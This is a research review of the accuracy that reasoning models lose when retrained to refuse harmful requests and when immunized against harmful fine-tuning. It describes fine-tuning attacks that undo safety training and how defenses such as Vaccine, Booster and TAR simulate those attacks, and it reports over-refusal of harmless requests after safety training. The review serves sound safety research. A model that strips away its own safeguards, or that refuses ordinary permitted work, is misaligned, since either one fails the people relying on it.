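DirectRefusal went far beyond the chat model's level of 16.7%. A shorter run or a lower learning rate might have stopped near that level and preserved more accuracy, but Huang and colleagues report only one training recipe, and it was fairly aggressive. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) also trained reasoning models for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples, but with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the rate Huang and colleagues used.

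### Two more reasoning models

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and on LIMO-32B. For these models they report accuracy only on GPQA Diamond, where the original chat model scored 40.40%. Each cell lists accuracy, then the harmful score, both in percent.

| Model | Before realignment | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
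|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 / 60.40 | 35.35 / 0.80 | 51.52 / 30.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 / 50.70 | 40.40 / 6.30 | 54.55 / 42.10 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 / 29.50 | 34.85 / 1.20 | 41.41 / 30.50 |

The starting scores look reliable. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues measured GPQA Diamond scores of 56.6% for the same DeepSeek model and 38.4% for the chat model, each within about two points of the figure in *Safety Tax*.

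Training on DirectRefusal brought the harmful score below 7% on all three models and lowered accuracy by 23.24 points on s1.1-32B, 15.16 on the DeepSeek model and 14.64 on LIMO-32B. None of them scored above the chat model's 40.40% accuracy afterward, and guessing would give about 25%.

SafeChain's effects varied much more. On the DeepSeek model, it lowered accuracy by only 1.01 points, or two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek-R1 model had written SafeChain's traces, so the safety data already resembled the DeepSeek model's own text. Later work tests this idea directly. But in this experiment SafeChain also did little for safety, reducing the harmful score by 8.6 points, compared with 29.6 on s1.1-32B. Training on familiar text may preserve a model's reasoning, or the model may just learn very little from it, and a difference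 of two questions on one benchmark isn't enough to tell which.

Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8.08 points but left its harmful score effectively unchanged, at 30.5% compared with 29.5% before. At least some of the accuracy loss therefore seems to be a side effect of the training rather than a consequence of refusing, so it may be avoidable. The researchers, however, describe the safety tax as a seemingly unavoidable trade-off.

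### Whether the refusals caused the loss

Sun and colleagues attribute any drop in reasoning accuracy after safety training to that training, but training on almost any narrow dataset can make a model worse at other tasks. To isolate the effect of the refusals, researchers would have to train the same reasoning model on 1,000 harmless examples of the same form, such as simple questions with one fixed sentence of thinking and a short answer.

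*Safety Tax* does not test whether training on harmless examples in the same form as the refusals lowers accuracy just as much. If it did, the form of the data would be the cause, and developers could fix the problem by writing refusals differently. If it did not, learning to refuse would itself conflict with reasoning, and developers would need a different remedy.

### The missing chat-model control

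Huang and colleagues tested the original chat model but did not train it on DirectRefusal or SafeChain, so their results show that a reasoning model can lose a great deal of accuracy, but not that it loses more than a chat model would.

The comparison also depends on how one measures the loss. In percentage points, the reasoning model would almost certainly lose more because it started from a higher average. To lose as many points as s1.1-32B did with DirectRefusal, the chat model would have to fall from an average of 40.76% to 9.85%. That is barely possible, since guessing on GPQA Diamond is enough for an average of about 8%.

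The proportional loss is more informative. DirectRefusal removed 49% of s1.1-32B's average accuracy, and the same proportional loss would take the chat model down to about 21%. The study didn't train the chat model on refusals, so we can't tell whether its accuracy would have fallen that far, or at all. This also limits the finding that DirectRefusal left the reasoning model below the chat model, since only the reasoning model had been through refusal training. If the same training had lowered the chat model to 25%, for example, the reasoning model would still have been the more accurate of the two.

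Other studies of chat models are a poor substitute for a controlled comparison. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on safety data alone, it lost 11% to 13% of its accuracy on GSM8K. Training on SafeChain reduced s1.1-32B's average accuracy by a similar proportion, 11%. This may well be a coincidence, because the experiments used different models, data, benchmarks and training methods, but it doesn't suggest that reasoning models lose more accuracy than chat models. DirectRefusal's 49% reduction looks unusual by comparison, but none of those studies trained a chat model on anything like DirectRefusal at the same learning rate.

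Chat models were known to lose other abilities during alignment long before *Safety Tax*. The survey by Wang and colleagues places it beside earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chat models to be helpful and harmless. That earlier work found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

An experiment in *STAR-1* comes closest to the missing control. Wang, Tu and colleagues trained three reasoning models and three chat models of matching sizes, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 safety examples, once with the thinking traces and once without. Removing the traces lowered the average share of answers that a classifier judged safe from 92.7% to 74.3% for the reasoning models, but raised it from 93.1% to 96.7% for the chat models. So the same safety data can suit one type of model and not the other, and a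 fair control would probably have to train the chat model on refusals without thinking traces.

For the trained chat models, however, *STAR-1* reports only safety scores. Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest that chat models are more prone to catastrophic forgetting when trained on data with long traces. That would mean chat models sometimes lose more reasoning accuracy than reasoning models do, but the paper gives no mathematics, code or science results for the chat models to support this. Testing them on the same benchmarks as the reasoning models would have provided much of the missing comparison.

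### Realignment compared with mixing

The study also provides little evidence about mixing refusals into other training data. *Safety Tax* trained on refusals alone, whereas refusals made up at most one-eleventh of the data in the chat-model experiments of Bianchi and colleagues. When a few refusals are mixed with thousands of worked solutions, the solutions can teach a reasoning model to keep thinking at length about harmless questions. DirectRefusal contains no such solutions. But a customer's data may also lack long reasoning traces, in which case mixing in refusals would not preserve long reasoning.

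Huang and colleagues also did not fine-tune the realigned models further. They measured harmful scores immediately after safety training, before any customer had used the models, so even DirectRefusal's score of 0.8% might rise with more fine-tuning.

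## Do other studies find the same loss?

Other studies report anything from no loss to a fall of 40 percentage points on a single benchmark, and two reach opposite results with the same models and safety data. Training on refusals with an empty thinking trace severely reduced some models' reasoning accuracy, much as DirectRefusal did in *Safety Tax*. Training on refusals with varied traces usually reduced it only slightly. SafeChain's developers found almost no loss from it, but two later groups found a large one.

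### Studies that found little loss

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the *SafeChain* dataset from 50,000 requests in WildJailbreak, an existing collection. They had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answer each request five times and kept the request only if a safety classifier approved all five answers, which left 40,000 examples. More than half of these requests (22,112) are harmless, so a model trained on the full dataset is also trained on long reasoning about questions it should answer. Huang and colleagues drew their 1,000 SafeChain examples only from the harmful requests.

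Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-8B) on the full dataset. Neither model's accuracy changed by more than 3.4 points on GSM8K, MATH500 or LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. On AIME 2024, R1-7B solved two fewer problems than before and R1-8B solved eight more. HumanEval scores rose by 24 points for R1-7B and 10 for R1-8B.

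The large gains probably have little to do with reasoning. R1-7B's HumanEval score rose almost as much, from 39.0% to 62.2%, when the researchers trained it on answers without thinking. It is more likely that the test settings lowered the original model's score. Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and they had to add a penalty on the code tests to stop it repeating itself. Sun and colleagues measured 89.6% on HumanEval for the same model before any safety training. If SafeChain training partly fixed such a problem, the improvement could hide a real loss.

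The answers without thinking came from a control experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered the same 40,000 requests. Training on its answers lowered LiveCodeBench accuracy from 39.3% to 14.5% on R1-7B and from 40.4% to 17.4% on R1-8B. The requests were identical, so the form or content of the answers must have caused the difference. But training on GPT-3.5's answers also made the models far safer. R1-7B's share of safe answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 36.4% to 95.2% with GPT-3.5's answers and only to 53.4% with SafeChain. As in *Safety Tax*, the dataset that preserved accuracy improved safety less.

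Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, achieved both safety and reasoning accuracy. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who trained chat models on o1-mini's answers.) They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, plus 100 harmless requests with long answers from DeepSeek-R1. The harmful requests were wrapped in text designed to trick a model into complying.

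The researchers compared six kinds of response. DeepSeek-R1 wrote three of them, one with its default prompt and two with prompts that told it to look for risks. GPT-4o wrote two shorter kinds, one with brief free-form thinking and one that checked the request against eight categories of harm. The last kind had an empty trace followed by the same one-sentence apology every time. The table shows the average length of each kind of response, including its trace, and average accuracy in percent on MATH500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench.

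| Safety data | Length in tokens | R1-7B | R1-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.4 | 47.2 | 80.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, default prompt | 566 | 58.8 | 45.1 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to look for risks | 435 | 58.6 | 46.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, stricter version | 397 | 58.9 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o, checklist | 176 | 57.4 | 45.3 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
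| GPT-4o, brief thinking | 155 | 59.7 | 42.8 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Empty trace, fixed apology | 17 | 58.4 | 44.3 | 66.8 | 54.4 |

Across the 20 runs whose data contained thinking, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average. The largest drop was 5.3 points, on R1-8B. These models also became much safer. Before training, between 52% and 63% of attacks got an unsafe answer. After training on any of the four kinds of data other than the default one, fewer than 15% did. This is good evidence that a reasoning model can learn to refuse reliably without losing much accuracy.

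The effects of the empty traces varied widely between models. R1-32B, the DeepSeek model that also appeared in *Safety Tax*, fell from 92.2% to 52.2% accuracy on MATH500. DirectRefusal had caused almost the same fall in s1.1-32B, so two groups have now found a large loss. But R1-32B's code score did not fall. Qwen3-14B lost 38 points on LiveCodeBench and less than 2 on MATH500, while R1-7B lost nothing on average. A general decline in reasoning probably wouldn't affect mainly mathematics in one model and mainly code in another. The models may instead have stopped thinking on some types of question.

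Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000 and tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as sources of the responses. Neither change affected accuracy much. They ran these tests only on R1-7B, the one model that even empty traces did not harm, so the results might differ on a more sensitive model.

### Studies that found a large loss

In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models on SafeChain with LoRA. To protect the models' reasoning, they added about 1,000 worked reasoning examples, from a dataset the paper calls s1K in one place and LIMO in another. Accuracy still fell by 13 to 25 points on GSM8K and by 9 to 15 on MATH500. The average drop was 15 points, less than the "approximately 20%" given in the paper's text.

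Two of the four models were the ones Jiang and colleagues used, which allows a direct comparison. Each cell shows percent accuracy before and after training on SafeChain.

| Model and benchmark | Jiang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, GSM8K | 81.0 → 79.5 | 92 → 71 |
| R1-7B, MATH500 | 83.4 → 83.6 | 83 → 70 |
| R1-8B, GSM8K | 74.1 → 74.1 | 88 → 63 |
| R1-8B, MATH500 | 86.6 → 83.2 | 81 → 66 |

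A third group's results support those of Li and colleagues. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained R1-7B on SafeChain and found that its reasoning scores on competition mathematics and the science questions of GPQA Diamond were "far below the original" model's. Training on the smaller STAR-1 dataset did less damage, mostly preserving accuracy on AIME but lowering it noticeably on GPQA Diamond.

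All three groups had a stake in the result. Jiang and colleagues were introducing SafeChain, while the other two used it as a baseline for their own methods and had less reason to look for its best settings. In Li and colleagues' results, SafeChain training reduced accuracy more on GSM8K's school arithmetic than on the harder problems of MATH500 in all four models. Weaker reasoning should lower accuracy on hard problems first, so some of the loss may come from something else, such as shorter working or answers in a form that the scoring program does not recognize.

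Li and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal representations of harmful material so that it produces nonsense instead of a harmful answer. They describe a drop in accuracy of nearly 10% on two models, OpenThinker-7B and R1-14B. Their figures show that both models lost 8 points on GSM8K, and that OpenThinker-7B lost 5 points and R1-14B lost 3 on MATH500. Neither model became much safer. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, OpenThinker-7B's harmful score fell from 43% to 41% and R1-14B's from 23% to 17%. The method worked well only on R1-8B, where it cut the harmful score from 33% to 2% and lowered accuracy by 3 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH500.

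Li and colleagues' own method, SafeReAct, assumes that reasoning training hides a model's ability to refuse without erasing it. They removed weights that matter for reasoning problems but not for safety data. The pruned R1-7B and R1-8B gave clearly fewer harmful answers, whereas removing a random 20% of the neurons made no difference.

SafeReAct uses the pruned model as a guide. The researchers give it harmful requests, each with a reminder not to produce harmful content, and record its internal states. They then train LoRA matrices in the original model so that its own states on harmful requests move toward the recorded ones. At the same time, a second loss keeps its states on reasoning problems from LIMO close to what they were. The combined loss at step t of T is

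$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

where L_align measures the distance from the pruned model's states and L_retain the distance from the original model's states on reasoning problems. The constant α sets the overall strength. Training begins with safety alone, and by the last step the two parts have equal weight. The model never has to imitate a written refusal.

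SafeReAct reduced the harmful score to 0% or 1% on JailbreakBench and on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and to between 2% and 5% on a third safety test, XSTest. It lowered accuracy by 0 to 2 points on each model and benchmark, a much smaller loss than SafeChain's in the same study. However, the main tests covered only GSM8K and MATH500, with no code, science or AIME. The result also depends on α. With the default value, R1-7B scored 91% on GSM8K, down from 92% originally. With three other values, it scored 86% to 88%, a loss of 4 to 6 points.

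### Which differences could explain the conflict

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also tested the two datasets from *Safety Tax*, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models on each one with LoRA and averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, with eight attempts at every problem. Training on DirectRefusal lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.9 for the 1.7-billion model and 0.2 for the 4-billion model. Training on SafeChain lowered it by 5.1, 3.9 and 0.5 points, respectively.

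DirectRefusal had only a small effect on accuracy, even though the training greatly changed the smallest model's behavior. After training, that model refused 83.6% of harmless test requests that sound dangerous, up from 5.2%, but it could still solve most of the mathematics problems it had solved before.

The table shows how the five studies trained their models. Accuracy changes are averages in percentage points. The average for Jiang and colleagues covers only mathematics benchmarks.

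| | Huang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | s1.1-32B and two other 32B models | R1-7B, R1-8B | R1-7B, R1-8B, R1-32B, Qwen3-14B | R1-7B, R1-8B, R1-14B, OpenThinker-7B | Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B |
| Weights trained | All | Not stated | Not stated | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Apparently 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Not stated for SafeChain | 1 × 10⁻⁵ by default |
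| Epochs | 5 | 2 | Not stated | Not stated for SafeChain | As in the original papers |
| Safety data | 1,000 examples | 40,000, over half of them harmless | 1,000, plus 100 harmless | Full SafeChain | DirectRefusal or SafeChain |
| Traces | One fixed sentence, or long | Long | Brief to long, or empty | Long | One fixed sentence, or long |
| Reasoning problems added | No | No | No | About 1,000 | No |
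| Change in accuracy | −30.9 with DirectRefusal, −7.1 with SafeChain (s1.1-32B) | −2.7 on R1-7B, +7.7 on R1-8B | −0.8 with thinking, −8.8 with empty traces | −15.0 | −0.2 to −4.3 with DirectRefusal, −0.5 to −5.1 with SafeChain |

The amount of safety data does not explain the conflict. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on 80,000 examples, counting repeats, and Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 5,000, but Huang and colleagues found the larger loss. Zhang and colleagues also tested RealSafe-R1-32B, a finished model that another group had trained on 15,000 safety examples. It averaged 72.3%, only 1.2 points below the original model.

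Short traces alone are not enough to cause a large loss. Training on responses of about 155 tokens reduced accuracy no more, on average, than training on responses three times as long. The losses in R1-32B and Qwen3-14B came from training on responses with no thinking at all, or perhaps from repeating the same response a thousand times. These experiments cannot separate the two causes, because all the responses with empty traces were identical.

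The learning rate probably explains part of the loss in *Safety Tax*. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rate on R1-7B, its reasoning accuracy declined markedly, even though the responses contained thinking. They recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate that Huang and colleagues used. A low rate doesn't make every dataset safe to use, though, since R1-32B lost 40 points on MATH500 in a run that seems to have used the recommended rate. The learning rate also can't explain why DirectRefusal did so much more damage than SafeChain in *Safety Tax*, because both runs used the same settings.

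Reasoning accuracy can fall sharply without full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used LoRA and saw a drop of 15 points. Lee and colleagues also used LoRA but saw little loss. The two studies applied it rather differently, though. Li and colleagues attached LoRA to every linear module, while Lee and colleagues used it only on the query and value projections in each attention layer.

Some models clearly lose more accuracy than others, but size doesn't reliably predict which ones. The smallest model lost the most in Lee and colleagues' experiments, while the largest lost the most when Zhang and colleagues used empty traces. The amount and type of earlier reasoning training may matter more, but none of these studies varied that training while keeping the rest of the model fixed.

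The choice of benchmark could explain some of the smaller disagreements. Sun and colleagues found that training on STAR-1 lowered average accuracy by 2.5 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, 4.0 on R1-7B and 4.7 on R1-14B. On R1-7B, the largest losses were 6.1 points on HumanEval and 4.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues saw no overall loss in a 7B model trained on STAR-1, but they used neither of these benchmarks. The studies with the most reassuring results, by Jiang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, did not test science.

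The studies' results for SafeChain on R1-7B and R1-8B conflict, and missing training details leave the conflict unresolved. Li and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, as DeepSeek recommends, while the original study used greedy decoding. Their GSM8K scores before SafeChain training were 11 to 14 points higher, so artificially low starting scores may have hidden some of the loss in the original study. After training, R1-7B scored 71% in Li and colleagues' study and 79.5% in the original, even though greedy decoding should, if anything, have lowered the original study's score. The training itself was therefore probably more damaging in the later study. Resolving the conflict would require testing the trained models from both studies with the same decoding and scoring program.

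### Mixing refusals with reasoning data

Mixing in refusal data barely reduced chat models' performance, but in those experiments refusals were a small addition to training for another task. Most of the studies above instead trained mainly on safety data and added a little other data to limit the damage. Their results still give some idea of how much mixing can help a reasoning model.

A small share of reasoning data is evidently not enough to prevent a loss. Li and colleagues added 1,000 reasoning examples, which would make up about 2% of a mixture with SafeChain's 40,000 examples. They may have reduced the loss, but the study has no SafeChain run without them for comparison.

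In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, long thinking about harmless questions also did not protect R1-32B, at least when the questions were not mathematics problems. The answers to the 100 harmless requests averaged 1,428 tokens, so they supplied about nine-tenths of the training text in the run with empty traces, yet the model still lost 19 points on average. The harmless examples did limit over-refusal. R1-7B refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones when trained without these examples, but at most 12% when trained with them. Its reasoning accuracy stayed close to the original in both cases.

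Sun and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of mixing, though they used reinforcement learning instead of supervised training. Their method, SAVeR², rewards R1-7B for safe responses to harmful requests and for correct solutions to reasoning problems in the same training steps. It also adjusts the safety part of each step so that it does not conflict with the reasoning part. The model scored 93.1% on MATH500 and 33.7% on LiveCodeBench with the full method, compared with 90.6% and 30.1% without the reasoning problems.

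That comparison overstates the benefit of mixing, because the adjustment cannot work without reasoning problems. Sun and colleagues also tested the mixture without the adjustment, and the model scored 90.6% on MATH500 and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench. Mixing alone made no difference in mathematics and gained 2.4 points in code, or four problems out of 166. Even the full method left the model 6 points below its original LiveCodeBench score of 39.8%.

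DeepSeek's last training stage for R1 also combined reasoning and safety training, but the finished model's scores reflect both, so they can't show how much the safety training reduced reasoning accuracy.

A direct test would train two copies of the same chat model on the same reasoning data, with refusals added for only one of them. None of the experiments described here does this. The chat-model results suggest that adding refusals would reduce accuracy only slightly, particularly if each refusal included some reasoning. But the loss could be larger, since training on just 1,000 very short examples harmed R1-32B's reasoning accuracy.

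A customer's data may pose a greater risk to accuracy than the refusals mixed into it. Fine-tuning on the GPT-3.5 answers more than halved LiveCodeBench accuracy, and those answers included responses to 22,112 harmless requests, all without thinking traces. Jiang and colleagues did not train on the harmless responses separately, so it is unknown how much of the drop those responses caused. If they caused much of it, fine-tuning on ordinary short answers would lower a reasoning model's accuracy even without refusals.

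## What does immunization before release cost?

Immunization can lower a chat model's accuracy much more than the papers that introduced these defenses suggest. On MMLU-Pro, Booster lowered scores by 8 to 20 percentage points and TAR by 27, and two Llama models immunized with T-Vaccine did no better than guessing. Token Buncher, a newer defense, barely lowered accuracy, even on a reasoning model, though the test probably cut off the longest thinking traces. None of the studies behind these figures shows how Vaccine, Booster or TAR affects long reasoning.

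The losses look larger here mainly because researchers measured them at a different stage. The papers that introduced Vaccine and Booster reported little loss in models tested after a customer's fine-tuning, on the customer's own task. The newer studies mostly test models right after immunization, when a developer would publish them, so the loss they find is a safety tax in the strict sense.

### How the methods work

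Vaccine, Booster and TAR build on ordinary safety training, which lowers a safety loss L_s(θ). This loss is the average prediction error of a model with weights θ on safe answers to harmful questions. Each method adds a stand-in for the future attack. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues reviewed fifteen such defenses in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) and found that the stand-in was always limited, for example to a small disturbance or a short simulated attack.

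The general formula for these defenses also includes a capability loss L_c(θ), which measures prediction error on harmless tasks and is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. But it can protect only the abilities its examples cover, so a set of short harmless answers may do little to preserve long reasoning.

**Vaccine** disturbs the hidden activations, which are the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. Harmful fine-tuning shifts these activations, so Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing under the worst shift δ of a limited size ρ:

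$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; L_s(\theta, \delta)$$

At each training step, the model first processes a batch of harmful questions with safe answers, and the training program computes the gradient g of the safety loss with respect to the activations. When ρ is small, the most damaging shift points along this gradient:

$$\delta^{*} = \rho \, \frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

The program then adds δ* to the activations, runs the same batch again, and updates the weights to lower the loss despite the disturbance. T-Vaccine does this in only some layers and is more likely to pick those where harmful data produce large gradients.

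Vaccine disturbs activations that also carry the intermediate results of a calculation. To keep refusing under every small shift in its activations, a model can learn to refuse across a wider range of internal states, which may include those produced by some harmless questions. It can also become less sensitive to small differences between activations, and some of those differences may matter in mathematics.

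**Booster** works on the weights. It uses a harmful loss L_h(θ), the prediction error on harmful answers, which falls as a model learns to give them. Booster simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning with length α:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \, \frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_h(\theta)\|}$$

It then minimizes

$$L_s(\theta) + \lambda \left[ L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta') \right]$$

The bracketed term is the amount the model would learn from that one step, and λ sets how heavily Booster penalizes it. For small α, the term is approximately α‖∇L_h(θ)‖. Booster therefore favors weights where the harmful gradient is small, so that an attacker makes slow progress at first.

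Harmful answers consist mostly of ordinary language, including correct grammar, facts and step-by-step explanations. Many of the weights that affect the harmful loss must therefore also affect harmless answers, and Booster may make those answers worse when it changes these weights. If a customer's data resembles the harmful examples in form, Booster could also slow learning from that data, so the model would improve less.

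**TAR** simulates a longer attack. Starting from z₀ = θ, it takes K steps of harmful fine-tuning:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \, \nabla L_h(z_t)$$

The original version takes 64 steps and uses a more elaborate update rule than this one. TAR then adjusts the starting weights so that the attacked copy z_K remains safe. In the general form given by Zloczower and colleagues, it minimizes

$$L_s(\theta) + L_c(\theta) + \lambda \, R(z_K(\theta))$$

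where the penalty R is low if the attacked copy still behaves safely.

To minimize R exactly, the training program would have to trace how a small change in θ affects every later step. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta R = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1}) \, \nabla R(z_K)$$

where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the harmful loss at step t. This is very expensive for a model with billions of weights. A common shortcut treats every bracket as the identity, so the program computes the gradient at the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyzes this shortcut and derives a bound on its error that grows with the number of steps the real attacker takes.

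This makes TAR's training a plausible source of damage. A correction that suits the attacked copy may be wrong for the model the developer will release, and only the other terms of the loss counteract it. The same 2026 paper gives some evidence of this from its own method, PATCHER, which simulates 300 attack steps and reuses the resulting weight change many times. When its developers trained only on the attacked copy, the model sometimes became incoherent before any real attack. They avoided this by weighting the attacked and unattacked versions equally.

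These methods also take longer to run. In the PATCHER experiments, Vaccine took 1.3 times as long as ordinary safety training, TAR 2.5 times and Booster 3.3 times.

### Accuracy right after immunization

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, applied seven defenses to Llama-3-8B, its chat version Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-8B, mostly using the settings from the defenses' original papers. They measured each model's accuracy on 560 MMLU-Pro questions, with a standard error of about 2 points. Guessing gives about 10%.

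T-Vaccine and CTRL lowered the two Llama models' scores from 38–46% to 7–9%. The models immunized with T-Vaccine usually copied one of the worked examples in the prompt, stopped before giving an answer, or answered wrongly. Without the worked examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored only 7%, refusing many harmless questions and getting others wrong. The refusals are consistent with the idea that this kind of training makes a model refuse across too wide a range of internal states.

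The original tests of T-Vaccine could easily have missed this. Hossain and colleagues repeated one of those tests on Llama-2-7B to check their version of the defense. After fine-tuning, the model reached 91.2% accuracy on the customer's task, close to the published 92.4%. They suggest that T-Vaccine may not have been designed to work well before fine-tuning. That may be acceptable for a company that fine-tunes every model it serves, but many people use published models without fine-tuning them.

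CTRL's loss probably comes mostly from the training data or settings, not from its defensive method. The method rewrites the training answers into more predictable text, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. Hossain and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data without the rewriting, and it scored 3% on questions without worked examples, compared with 8% for CTRL. They describe no such control for T-Vaccine, Booster or TAR, so some of the losses from those methods may also come from ordinary training.

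To test TAR, Hossain and colleagues used a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers had released. It scored 18%, compared with about 45% for the original model. In 22% of its responses, it wrote out an answer without the letter the prompt asked for, and the scoring program marked these responses wrong. The main text attributes 8 points of the loss to this problem, but when another language model regraded the answers, the score rose by only 6 points, to 24%, which is still about 21 points below the original model. TAR's developers had reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7% on the easier MMLU test.

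Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for Booster and for a simpler version of TAR that simulates only one attack step. The new settings cut Booster's accuracy loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14 points to 8, and the simpler TAR's loss on Llama-3-8B from 13 points to 7. Accuracy improved in five of the six combinations of model and defense, even though the search aimed only to make the models safer after a weak attack. Results from default settings therefore probably overstate how much accuracy a careful developer would lose.

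The models gained little protection in return. Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they help with a harmful request. After a full-strength LoRA attack, models defended with Booster or the simpler TAR scored at least 0.82, even with better settings. Booster did well only against a weakened attack on Qwen3-8B, where the version with better settings lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07. The released TAR model resisted somewhat better, lowering the highest score across all attacks by 0.12.

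Qwen3-8B is the most relevant of these models because it can write thinking traces. It scored 59% on MMLU-Pro before any defense. But Hossain and colleagues do not say whether its thinking mode was on, so we can't tell from their results whether a defense damaged its long reasoning.

A large drop on MMLU-Pro makes a drop in mathematics likely. Hossain and colleagues compared several benchmarks across 48 combinations of model and attack. MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% in 28 of them, and in 79% to 89% of those 28, instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding scores each fell by at least 10% too. But the comparison covered attacks rather than defenses, and it does not show that mathematics scores hold steady whenever MMLU-Pro scores do.

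### Why answer letters say little about reasoning

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses (Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, SDD, VAA and a method they call SAM-unlearning) to four models, including Qwen3-8B. They then fine-tuned each defended model on harmful data at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the final StrongREJECT scores of all six defended models were within 0.013 of the undefended model's score.

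They also tracked capability with 600 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, which cover general knowledge, common misconceptions, everyday situations and elementary science. Some defenses lowered accuracy at release. Undefended Zephyr-7B scored 66.4%, compared with 57.4% with CTRAP and 42.5% with VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. Qwen3-8B scored 45.5% with VAA. The defense probably lowered its accuracy substantially, because the undefended model scored 59% on the harder MMLU-Pro questions in tests by Hossain and colleagues, although the two scoring methods differ.

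In this test, the scoring program gives the model a question with lettered choices, reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next token, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. The model makes only this one prediction per question and never writes an answer, whereas each part of a long thinking trace depends on what came before.

Small errors can therefore add up in a long trace without showing in the letter score. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, and the model has a 0.2% chance of making an uncorrected mistake at each step. It will finish without such a mistake about 90% of the time. If immunization raises the chance to 1% per step, that success rate falls to about 60%, while the score on a test of single predictions might change by less than one point.

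The letter score could also stay the same if a defense cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces to a single sentence, as the refusals in DirectRefusal might have done to s1.1-32B, because the test leaves no room for reasoning. The score wouldn't show whether the model had stopped checking its work or going back after a mistake, either.

The score can also fall when no knowledge has been lost. Llama-2-7B-chat immunized with Vaccine scored 45.1% at release and 53.7% after harmful fine-tuning at the highest learning rate. This fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model much science or common sense, so it probably knew many of the correct answers already, and immunization had made it less likely to pick the right letter.

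Zloczower and colleagues describe their score as a proxy and do not present it as a full benchmark. They also used it to choose the settings for four of the six defenses, including Vaccine. The score was a reasonable way to check thousands of saved models for general collapse, but it provides almost no evidence about long reasoning.

### What happens to written mathematics

In *TOKEN BUNCHER*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested immunized chat models on mathematics problems that require a written solution. They compared their own defense, Token Buncher, with the earlier defenses RepNoise, CTRAP, SEAM and Booster. RepNoise pushes the model's internal states for harmful answers toward random noise. CTRAP and SEAM are designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500 before any further fine-tuning.

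| Defense | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 70.4 | 52.0 |
| RepNoise | 51.8 | 66.8 | 39.8 |
| CTRAP | 43.8 | 45.0 | 34.4 |
| Booster | 45.0 | 53.2 | 25.8 |
| SEAM | 48.6 | 38.6 | 22.0 |
| Token Buncher | 62.8 | 72.8 | 53.0 |

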